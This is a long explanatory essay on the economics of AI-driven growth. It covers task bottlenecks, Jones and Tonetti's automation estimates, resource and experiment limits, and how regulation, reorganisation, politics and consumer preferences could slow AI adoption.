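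To speed up growth in the rest of the economy, AI would have to speed up research on medicines, materials, energy and machinery. Jones points out that infinitely many theories can fit any set of facts, so even a brilliant theorist needs new experiments to choose between them. An AI system that needed a particle accelerator larger than the Large Hadron Collider to test its ideas would have to wait for people or machines to build one. Chan and colleagues add that it takes time to comply with regulations and set up supplies of specialised materials. They accept that even AI that is better than people at most things might not speed up technological progress much.

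Suppose AI nevertheless multiplied research effort tenfold in every field, and that effort then grew by 4% a year as before. With the illustrative numbers from the start of this section, technology growth would jump from 1.2% to 12% a year. It would fall below 5% within five years and to about 3% after ten, and then drift back towards 1.2%. The lasting effect would be on the level of productivity, which would end up twice as high as otherwise.

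Sustaining high growth would require research effort to keep multiplying. If people still did most of the work in production and received 65% of income, growth of 20% a year in income per person would need TFP growth of about 13%, and research effort would have to grow by about 43% a year. The world's AI computing capacity is growing much faster, more than threefold a year according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Laboratories, test sites and clinical trials are not growing that fast. Better software could fill part of the gap until it reached its own limits. After that, research could expand only through new computers, laboratories and power stations, so a lasting tenfold rise in growth would also depend on machines that can build them.

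## Tasks and resources that AI cannot multiply

Many economists accept that machines could replace workers and researchers but still expect growth to rise slowly. Production depends on many different tasks, and machines will probably learn them at different times. Until machines can do all the essential tasks, the limited time people have for the remaining ones holds back overall production. Land, energy and waiting time might still limit growth in an economy that no longer needed human workers.

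### O-rings and haircuts

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, in which a fault in one step of production can ruin the value of all the others. The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger helped inspire the theory. Better engines would not have saved the shuttle, because it was lost when the rubber seals between parts of its booster rockets, called O-rings, became brittle on an unusually cold launch day and leaked.

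Tasks that don't get faster can limit economic growth even when nothing fails. Suppose a town has 100 workers, half making shirts and half cutting hair, and customers always buy one haircut for every shirt. Shirt-makers become 4% more productive each year, but a haircut always takes the same time, so workers gradually move from making shirts to cutting hair. Output grows by about 2% a year at first, by 0.5% after fifty years and by less than 0.1% after a century, when 98 of the 100 workers are cutting hair.

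Haircuts also become expensive. Hairdressers are no faster than before, but they have to earn about as much as shirt-makers or they would leave to make shirts. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. According to slides by Jones (2025), this means growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than by what people already do well.

A desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, so computing power has doubled about every two years. Over the same period, US income per person kept growing by about 2% a year and did not quite triple. As Jones puts it, computers invert matrices (large tables of numbers) very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

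Computing's share of income supports this explanation. If computers could easily replace everything else, that share would have grown as computing became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. An elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 would produce this pattern. This is good evidence about the computers of the past fifty years but weaker evidence about AI, because most of those computers could do only what a programmer had spelled out in advance.

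### If some tasks became free

Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and everything else stays the same. Jones and Tonetti show that output is then multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

This follows from the building firm's formula, in which each task contributes one term to a sum. In a competitive economy, a task's share of that sum equals its share of spending. When σ is below 1, each quantity has a negative exponent, so an infinite quantity contributes zero and the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value. The sum is then raised to the power σ ÷ (σ − 1), which is also negative, so a smaller sum means more output.

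| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The figure for cognitive work is rough. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. At their preferred σ of 0.3, doing all of that work infinitely well would give a one-time increase in output of only 19% (their March 2026 draft gives 18%). Conversable Economist attributes the 19% to replacing half of the economy's inputs, but the formula gives a one-time increase of 35% for half.

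Like the building firm's table, the formula leaves out retraining. If all the displaced office workers took up physical work and did it as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%, even with no additional equipment. Many of them would be less capable at it, so the likely gain is somewhere in between.

### The last few tasks

Moving workers matters much more when machines take over nearly all tasks. In the next table, σ is 0.3, and people at first do every task and are spread evenly across them. Machines then become infinitely productive at some of the tasks.

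| Share of tasks that machines do | Output if nobody changes task | Output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 75% | 1.8 times | 7.2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti give the 3.6-fold gain for the case where people must always do 5% of tasks. If the whole workforce moved to those tasks, each would have twenty times as many people, and the gain would be 72-fold.

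Much of that gain has already happened. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81% of the tasks in US business in 2023, while workers received 58% of income. Raising the machines' share of tasks to 95% would multiply output by about 8.5 if machines were infinitely productive at those tasks and all displaced workers moved to the remaining ones. That is average growth of 11% a year if the change takes twenty years, or 24% if it takes ten. Real machines are less productive than that and people do not retrain so easily, so these figures are upper limits. But they show that output could grow extraordinarily fast for a decade or two even with permanent weak links.

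Afterwards, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. The gain, however large, would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

Growth can stay higher only while the list of human tasks keeps getting shorter. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out this logic in a 2019 paper on AI and growth, which Jones and Tonetti build on. In the 2019 model, bottlenecks may restrain growth, but automating all production and all research could make it explode. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on fewer of them, so each weak link gets more labour. If capital's share of income stays steady, the result is:

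growth of output per worker = rate at which people improve + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti measure an average rate of 1.7% a year. At that rate, automation alone gives growth of about 2.4%, close to the historical figure. Growth of 20% would require machines to take over nearly 14% of the remaining tasks every year, which would halve the number left about every five years. Growth that fast would also require enough investment to supply the machines.

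Fast growth therefore depends mainly on how quickly machines learn to do the tasks they can't yet do. Improving at tasks they already do adds little growth, as happened with computers. An AI system that became a thousand times better at writing software would add less to growth than one that learned to wire a house.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti combined official US accounts since 1950 with answers from ChatGPT to estimate how fast machines have been taking over tasks. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used OpenAI's Deep Research tool instead. Their latest full draft, version 0.4, dates from March 2026.

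The researchers first had the tool list the essential tasks in an industry, 100 of them for car-making. Each had to be a task that people could do in principle and that the industry had needed throughout the period. Engine assembly, exterior painting and factory management all qualify. The tool then judged what share of each task machines did in a series of years. For private business as a whole, the average share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

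In their accounts, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch as soon as the machine's cost falls to the worker's. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

They also estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity (TFP). The loss looks smaller over shorter periods. In retail, stopping in 1987 would have eliminated about half of TFP growth by 2017. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

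The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT. If the true automation rate were half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti told it to use only reputable, industry-specific sources, but these may contain little information about how much of a task machines did in an average factory in 1957. In their January 2026 draft, they called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

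### Two speeds of automation

For their simulations, Jones and Tonetti add the loop between output and research described in the previous section. In their version, better machines can also take over more tasks. The simulations run this loop at two speeds.

If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 would then be 13% higher than at the old growth rate. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always keep 3% of them.

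In a simulation where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation is better read as the forty years after all machines begin to improve like computers than as a forecast for particular dates, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the normal US rate.

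Newer simulations show somewhat faster growth. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls the computer-like case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth in this case reaches 13%, and Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives the year as 2040. The post also cites a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3. A lower σ would slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other settings as well.

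Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly the loop feeds itself. In the version where human tasks dwindle without ever quite disappearing, they approximate its strength as:

(rate at which people improve + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ current growth

Current growth here means 3% in total, including 1% from population growth. The strength is just under 1 if automation continues at its historical rate of 1.7% a year, and about 2 at the computer industry's rate of 4%. If the strength is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population.

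The threshold is an automation rate of 1.75%. The historical case falls short by 0.05 percentage points, far less than the likely error in ChatGPT's answers. The January draft put the economy above the threshold, while the March draft puts the strength at 0.95. The difference hardly matters for the coming decades. After forty years, incomes were 19% above the old trend in the January draft and 13% above it in the March draft. Near the threshold, growth accelerates so slowly that people could not tell for generations which side they were on. Even just below it, growth in the March model eventually climbs towards 19% a year.

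### Would AI follow the old pattern?

Critics of the model mostly question whether AI would automate work in the way tractors and spreadsheets did. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the model very reasonable as an account of the past but sees nothing in it specific to AI, since a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago.

He first objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves every task according to a fixed pattern. Real companies can direct research at the tasks that hold production back. They would have good reason to because, as Jones points out, weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns. If electricians' wages soared, a robot that could rewire an old building would be very valuable. But companies have always wanted to automate expensive work, and the historical automation rate already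 includes their efforts. For the rate to rise, AI would have to make such research easier to direct or much cheaper.

Coey also questions the separation between human and machine tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better computers don't make people better at the tasks they do without computers. But many people use AI as a partner, and it could make them better at the work that machines can't take over. The 0.5% rate at which people improve would then be too low. If AI tools raised it to 3% a year, an economy with permanent weak links would eventually grow by 3% a year instead of 0.5%, a large difference but still far from a tenfold rise.

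Coey's proposal to add digital workers would change more. Like the machine workers in earlier models, they would multiply through investment, so slow growth in human labour would no longer limit any task they could do. He also thinks AI may change the research process by helping scientists find and combine earlier results and choose better experiments. Jones and Tonetti set the return to research effort at one third, which leaves plenty of room for it to rise. Coey admits that the evidence so far is anecdotal, and that suggesting extensions to a model is far easier than building them.

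Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, largely accepts the model but disputes the dates. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he thinks robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may do some tasks for several more decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class or negotiating a delicate business deal. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. He adds that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of work.

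He seems right that most of the disagreement comes from differing views on the speed of automation, but his date for robots is much harder to accept. He relies partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and assumes that progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. He also cites research in which robots learned dexterous movements, but a robot that can tie a shoelace in a laboratory is a long way from one that can work in any building at a competitive cost. If general-purpose robots arrive in 2045 instead, his reasoning would put the same explosion about fifteen years later.

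Economists' estimates of σ may also be too low for the long run in a world with very cheap machine labour, because they come from times when the price of labour relative to machines changed fairly modestly. If human work cost a thousand times as much as machine work, firms would redesign whole products to avoid it. For example, rewiring an old house takes a skilled electrician, but robots might knock the house down and build a new one with the wires already in place. The history of computing is evidence against this argument, because computing became millions of times cheaper and its share of income still fell.

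Output could also shift towards things that need no human work. In Pascual Restrepo's model, growth depends only on bottleneck work, the tasks it could not continue without. Computers eventually take over all of that work, while people may keep some supplementary work. McCluskey similarly thinks that dementia care and sport might stay human without slowing the expansion of an industrial empire like Elon Musk's. Binder makes the same argument about doctors and babysitters.

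Consumers would gain less, because Baumol's cost disease would shift most of their spending to care, teaching and anything else that still took human time. Tasks that laws or customers reserve for people would have the same effect, even if machines could do them perfectly.

Human-level AI that could also do physical work would, by definition, remove most of these obstacles. If machines could do every task at a competitive cost, no human weak links would remain, and Jones and Tonetti's model would produce explosive growth. But human-level AI is usually defined as able to do nearly every task, not all of them. If the last 1% of tasks is essential, automating the other 99% would bring a large but limited gain, and only automating the rest would remove the limit.

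McCluskey concludes that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This is true of σ between human and machine tasks, but the same formula applies to anything else that is essential and hard to multiply.

### Land, energy and materials

Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. The limits this puts on output can be calculated for an economy where machines do all the work and a fixed quantity of natural resources receives 5% of income, as in Trammell and Korinek's example. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between resources and everything else is 1, output has no limit, and growth can eventually reach the 24% a year that they calculate. If σ is 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, and if σ is 0.3, the limit is 3.6 times. Growth of 30% a year would take the economy to 3.6 times its size in five years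 and 20 times in about eleven, so growth would have to slow before the economy reached whichever limit applied.

The limit rises if people and machines learn to get more from the same resources. A taller building provides more floor space on the same plot, and a lighter car uses less steel. If output per unit of resources improves by 5% a year, output can grow by 5% a year in the long run, even with a low σ. So a fixed resource can hold long-run growth down to the rate at which people and machines learn to use it more efficiently.

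Few resources are fixed in this strict sense over the next few decades. The sunlight reaching Earth carries several thousand times as much energy as people use today. If energy use rose in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would require all of that sunlight within about 35 years. Sunlight would therefore allow a transformation far larger than the industrial revolution, but not growth at that pace for a century.

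The supply of power stations is a more immediate problem than the supply of sunlight. McCluskey expects the important limits after 2030 to resemble energy shortages more than labour shortages. The time needed to build power stations would delay the fastest growth. But in Binder's simulation the power supply eventually doubles every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year and enough for explosive economic growth.

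Unlike fuel, metals can be reused. High copper prices encourage firms to recycle old cables, mine poorer ores or use aluminium instead, though each of these takes time, energy or new equipment. A shortage of one metal could delay a particular product for years without permanently limiting total output, unless that metal had no substitute. New mines also take years to open, which slows growth as other construction delays do.

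Land is harder to replace when people want it for its location. Robots could build millions of good houses, but they could not put them all beside the same park. As other goods became cheaper, people would probably spend more of their income competing for such places. Landowners would gain, and the number of houses could still grow rapidly elsewhere.

### Waiting for experiments

Experiments also take time that AI cannot always shorten. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of following patients in clinical trials. Even infinitely fast researchers would need those six years, so they would develop each drug only about 1.7 times as fast. They could do better by choosing more promising drugs to test, or by replacing some of the trials with simulations accurate enough for doctors to trust.

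A larger economy could run many more trials at once. Each trial would still take just as long, but there would be more results each year. Waiting for trials to finish would delay the first wave of discoveries by about six years without limiting how many there were.

Delays matter more when each discovery depends on the one before. If engineers had to test each generation of a technology for five years before starting on the next, and each generation doubled productivity, growth from this source could not exceed about 15% a year. To reach 30%, each generation would have to multiply productivity by 3.7. A treatment for ageing might take decades to prove, because researchers would have to see whether people lived longer, whereas programmers can test a new way of writing software in an afternoon.

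Other weak links within research have a similar effect. According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth even if AI automated research and development. If AI did half of all research, measured by cost, infinitely well, effective research effort would rise by about 35% with σ at 0.3. Under the previous section's illustrative numbers, technology growth would rise from 1.2% to about 1.6% a year and then gradually fall back.

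Slow experiments mainly restrain growth that comes from new ideas. Once a robot or a solar panel works, factories can make millions more without further experiments. An economy that can already replace its workers could therefore grow quickly for some time by copying existing technology, even while its scientists wait for results.

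## Laws, organisations and human choices that slow adoption

Even if machines could do every task and energy were plentiful, growth would depend on whether people put the machines to work. A hospital might have no licence to use an AI surgeon, an insurer might refuse to cover one, and patients might not want one. Cotra's definition ignores bans, but all of these obstacles could slow actual growth.

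### Delay, subtraction and caps

Suppose AI could make world output grow by 30% a year, compared with 3% without it. A fixed adoption lag would postpone that growth without reducing it. If firms always started using an advance ten years after it became profitable, growth would stay at 3% for ten years and then rise to 30%. From then on, output would still be only about a tenth of what it would have been without the lag.

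Other factors subtract from growth. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, for example, output grows about half a percentage point more slowly, which could offset an AI gain of the same size. To offset a gain of 25 percentage points, the population would have to shrink by about 20% a year, halving roughly every three years. If machines did most of the work, a falling population would barely affect output.

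A lasting rule or preference that reserves essential tasks for people can cap growth. By the weak-link formula, if people must always do 5% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, automation can raise output at most 72-fold. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in about 16 years.

| World output as a multiple of today's | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
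|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, 3% growth | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| AI with no brake, 30% growth | 13.8 | 190 | 36,000 |
| Ten-year delay | 1.3 | 18.5 | 3,500 |
| One point subtracted | 12.8 | 163 | 26,500 |
| Cap at 72 times | 13.8 | 72 | 72 |

Slow adoption could hold growth at 3% only if the adoption lag grew by almost eleven months every year. After twenty years, output would be about a hundredth of what the technology allowed, and anyone who found a way round the obstacles could make a fortune.

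Slow adoption lowers growth if the total gain from AI is limited. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a 10,000-fold rise in output. Spread evenly over 80 years, it would mean growth of 12% a year, well below their threshold for explosive growth. The same rise over 35 years would mean 30% a year. A tenfold rise would have to happen within about nine years to match that rate.

### A billion little bottlenecks

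Clancy and Besiroglu debated what would happen once AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do. Besiroglu defined explosive growth as ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, and put the chance of it at 65%. Clancy put the chance at 10–20%, and thought that if it happened, growth would probably be near the low end of what counts as explosive.

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. In the United States, carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission, and drug companies have to run clinical trials. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and plumbers need licences. Much practical knowledge has never been written down, so even a capable robot might have to learn a job as slowly as a human apprentice. Some of AI's work would also cancel out, such as when rival advertisers competed for the same customers or companies fought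 over patents.

He doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth. But each would slow a different part of the economy, while the parts that none of them slowed would become cheap and shrink as a share of GDP.

Besiroglu replied that earlier machines took over small parts of production and required expensive changes to everything around them, whereas AI that could do whatever a person can do might take over many tasks at once. The remaining bottlenecks would also become very profitable to remove, and removing the last of them would release all the output they had held back. Clancy answered that companies have always had good reason to automate expensive work, and that growth has not accelerated even though they spend far more on research than they did a century ago.

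A long list of obstacles is more likely to prevent explosive growth if the obstacles are independent of one another. Suppose there are nine, each with a 10% chance of preventing it. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 61%. If they all depend on the same thing, it could be as low as 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles largely do depend on one thing, which is how good large numbers of AI systems will be at solving problems. This is a good reply to someone who adds up the chances that each obstacle alone prevents explosive growth, but a weaker reply to Clancy, who argues that bottlenecks slow growth through their combined effect.

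Part of the disagreement is about what the AI can do. Clancy includes robots and training data among his bottlenecks, but AI that could do nearly every task at a competitive cost would already have overcome those. With such AI, his case rests on laws, preferences, waiting times and wasteful competition. He also distrusts economic models applied this far outside past experience, which is a reason for uncertainty more than for a low probability. Besiroglu ended the debate by suggesting that any probability between 25% and 75% would fairly reflect the evidence.

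### Regulation and liability

The economist Tyler Cowen expects the most regulated and publicly funded sectors to be the slowest to adopt AI. In *Tyler Cowen*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guesses that government, healthcare, education and non-profit organisations make up about half of the US economy. He thinks replacing the organisations there that fail to use AI might take 30 years, so fast growth elsewhere would raise the overall rate only modestly.

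Cowen argues that a few very fast sectors cannot sustain fast growth overall. This can be tested with a hypothetical economy split into two equal halves, one growing by 40% a year and the other by 2%, with a σ of 0.5 between them. Total growth falls from 18% in the first year to 7% in the sixth and 3.5% in the tenth, because the fast half accounts for a shrinking share of total spending. This supports his claim, but output still rises 2.3-fold over the decade, an average of almost 9% a year, and growth could surge again once the slow half starts adopting AI.

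Cowen's own estimate is much lower. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he says AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth, and calls this "very much a guess". New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports that he still expected growth to rise from about 2% to 2.5%. His division of the economy explains why growth might fall short of 40%, but for the gain to be as small as half a point, even the lightly regulated half would have to adopt AI slowly.

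Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously because training advanced AI requires so much computing power that governments can find the data centres. They say governments could slow AI down by restricting very large training runs, banning AI from certain work unless a person supervises it, or interpreting copyright law so strictly that developers could not use much of their data.

They argue that to prevent explosive growth, such rules would have to cover most of the world and last for decades. The rules would also have to become stricter over time, because training keeps getting cheaper. Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the cost of training a given system falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 after ten years, and governments would have to watch a huge number of small developers. The human brain reaches human-level ability with very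 little energy and data, so the cost could in principle fall a long way.

This is a strong argument against relying on limits to training, but rules on using AI are much easier to enforce. A government can stop hospitals from replacing surgeons with AI without finding every computer, because it already inspects hospitals. Such rules could easily outlast limits on training, although each covers only one kind of work.

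Liability could have a similar effect without a ban. Suppose a law firm must have a lawyer check every contract that AI drafts, because the firm is responsible for mistakes. If checking a contract takes a fifth of the time that drafting it used to take, each lawyer can handle at most five times as many contracts, however fast the AI becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that unreliable AI might leave people with a quarter of all tasks. They think this could plausibly prevent explosive growth if σ is about a third, but they consider both assumptions pessimistic.

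They also look for historical examples of governments suppressing a technology that could raise output tenfold, and find hardly any comparable cases. The closest is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers defeated these rules from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government repealed them. But Britain was trying to stop other countries from using machines it used freely itself, so we can learn little from this case about a country that restricts its own industries.

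Some researchers think nuclear weapons are a better guide to AI regulation than nuclear power, because AI offers large economic and military advantages. Arms control has not prevented the spread of nuclear weapons, but it may have helped to limit them to nine countries in eighty years. Those nine countries produce more than half of world output, so AI could transform most of the world economy even if it spread no further than nuclear weapons have.

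Clancy expects governments to update their rules eventually, though slowly, because democratic lawmaking is slow. Cowen gives the example of a drug that would have taken 20 years to develop and now takes ten, but still has to pass clinical trials. Both describe delays. Regulation would cap growth only if voters kept a restriction in place even as it cost them more every year.

### Reorganising firms

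Organisations can be slow to adopt AI even when the law allows it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new AI methods have to become useful products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. This last step can take decades. For example, factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and production lines around electricity and trained their workers differently.

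Cowen suggests visiting a committee at an ordinary state university that is planning how to use AI in teaching. AI could easily write the committee's report, but carrying out the plan would still depend on people. He also points out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although engineers have long known how to provide it.

Reorganisation can even lower productivity at first. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, after work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI for two years. Its measured output falls by 10%, because statisticians do not count the new procedures as an investment. If output per worker then rises by 20%, the company ends up producing more than it did before. Weak early results are therefore not enough reason to dismiss AI. But the J-curve can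 also be used to excuse failure, because a company whose project has failed would show the same fall in output for the first two years.

Besiroglu replies that AI able to do a whole job would require less reorganisation than electric motors did. An AI accountant could use the same software and answer the same emails as the person it replaced. This seems right for whole jobs, but today's AI more often does part of a job, so managers have to rearrange the rest.

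Patel objects that China grew by about 10% a year for decades, which suggests organisations can change quickly. Cowen answers that China started extremely poor. Its firms could also copy factories and methods that already worked elsewhere, whereas the first firms to reorganise around human-level AI would have nobody to copy. China's growth is good evidence that institutions can cope with growth far above 3%, but not that they could cope with 30%.

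The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share kept rising at that rate, six points a year, it would reach 80% in roughly ten years. If it followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it would reach 80% in about seven.

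A firm can count as a user even if its staff hardly use AI. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) summarises a survey in which employees reported using AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, less than 5% of a 40-hour week. They expected it to raise productivity by 0.92% over three years. In the speech *The AI Moment?*, Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco president Daly (2026) says adoption is still evolving and warns that transformations take time.

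Programmers use AI more heavily than most workers, so their results may show what to expect in other jobs. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. These figures are consistent with writing code having been a little over a third of the work behind each release, if everything else took as long as before. Programmers still have to review and test the code and decide what is worth releasing.

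Human review could remain a bottleneck for years if companies don't trust AI to check its own work. But companies can remove this bottleneck without asking a government or persuading customers, and they have good reason to try. The lack of extra downloads may be harder to fix, since people have limited time to try new software.

### Political resistance

When Patel asked Cowen what the bottlenecks were, Cowen pointed to the audience and said, "Humans." He expects much more opposition once AI visibly changes everyday life. Most of it would come from parents who had prepared their children for a different world and didn't want this one, rather than from people who fear extinction. He predicts a massive fight and says he has no idea who will win.

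Faster growth could provoke stronger resistance of this kind, which could keep growth at a moderate rate for a long time. If AI replaced 1% of jobs a year, most of those affected might retire or find other work before they organised. If it replaced 15% a year, millions of people would lose their jobs between one election and the next, and politicians would have strong reasons to intervene.

Besiroglu worries that AI could weaken the opposition as well as provoke it, which might let the people who profit from AI write the rules. Workers have political power partly because the economy needs them. If their labour lost most of its value, strikes would lose their force. Governments could use AI to suppress protests, and companies could build data centres far from cities, where they would be harder to sabotage.

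Clancy objects that Besiroglu's argument assumes AI is already extremely powerful. As long as workers are still essential, they can resist effectively, and their resistance might delay the AI that would make them unnecessary. The argument is much more convincing for a country that has already automated most work than for one that is about to start.

Governments could also reduce the opposition by sharing the gains. If 20% growth funded generous incomes for everyone who lost a job, many voters might accept it. Some would still object to losing their profession or social position, which money cannot fully replace.

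### A preference for people

Some customers will want a person even if a machine does the work better. People still watch human chess players even though computers beat all of them, and they go to live concerts even though they can hear the best recordings at home. Clancy adds that many students prefer to learn in person and that voters may insist on human judges and politicians.

A company can't fix such a preference as it could a bad procedure, so the preference could plausibly cause a lasting cap. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how high the cap would be if machines produced everything else in unlimited quantities. The two columns on the right show their results when displaced workers move into the reserved tasks. The other column shows what their formula gives when nobody changes jobs.

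| Share of tasks reserved for people | Nobody changes jobs, σ = 0.33 | Everyone moves, σ = 0.33 | Everyone moves, σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 times | 89 times | 36,000 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 32 times | 3,200 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 8 times | 128 times |

They think 5–10% is a realistic share and σ is about 0.7, so they expect output to rise at least a thousandfold before preferences stop it. Even the eightfold gain would produce growth of about 30% a year if it happened within eight years. They conclude that preferences are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

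That seems too confident. Their higher figures assume that a former lorry driver can become as good a therapist or musician as the people already doing the job. Nobody has measured what share of tasks customers would reserve for people if AI were much better than it is today. And the thousandfold rise they expect is far above the limit if σ is as low as Jones and Tonetti assume.

People's preference for human services may fade. Someone who pays $100 for a human tutor when an AI tutor costs $80 might change their mind when the AI tutor costs $1 and teaches better. Children who grow up with AI teachers may not find them strange. Human service could instead become a luxury that people want more as they grow richer, like handmade furniture after factories made furniture cheap.

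Erdil and Besiroglu add that AI systems might one day own property and buy things for themselves, in which case human tastes would no longer determine all prices.

### Choosing to go slowly

A society might also slow AI down because it thinks the benefits are not yet worth the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how quickly a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. In their model, if a disaster happens, some industries cannot go back to the old technology, and the damage is proportional to how capable the new technology has become.

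In their example, there is initially a 20% chance that the technology has a disastrous flaw. If it does, the flaw takes an average of 20 years to appear, so the estimated risk falls with each year that passes without a disaster, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to introduce the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least harm, and to add others as confidence grows.

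Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the growth gain is larger because the technology is then more dangerous if something goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a delay of a few years matters relatively little.

This result doesn't extend to explosive growth. The model requires the new technology's growth rate to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% in the example. At 30% growth, the value of all future output would be infinite, so the calculation would no longer work. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich society as to a poor one. If potential damage is small compared with what the technology produces, their result reverses, and faster growth favours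 faster adoption.

Another crucial assumption is that society learns about the danger just by waiting. Gans shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the conclusion can change if people discover harms by using AI. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, which is especially useful if people can still reverse the adoption. Learning through use seems sensible for AI tutors that make pupils lazy, but if AI might help someone make a biological weapon, the first harm could be far too severe to justify learning this way.

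*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It proposes an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows. A company cannot exceed the cap, but one that knows of a hidden danger may go more slowly, which also protects the public. The regulator therefore does at least as well as if it controlled the technology directly, even though it knows less than the company.

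Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend first deciding whether to release a system immediately or test it in a restricted setting, then using any test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They argue that taxes alone cannot achieve the best outcome, because regulators cannot observe what developers really expect.

These models show why a sensible society might choose slow adoption, but they don't predict whether it will. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies that don't bear all the harm from a disaster adopt the technology too quickly. Most of the policies would delay growth rather than cap it, because the restrictions loosen if the technology proves safe. A society that kept finding new dangers could restrict the technology indefinitely.

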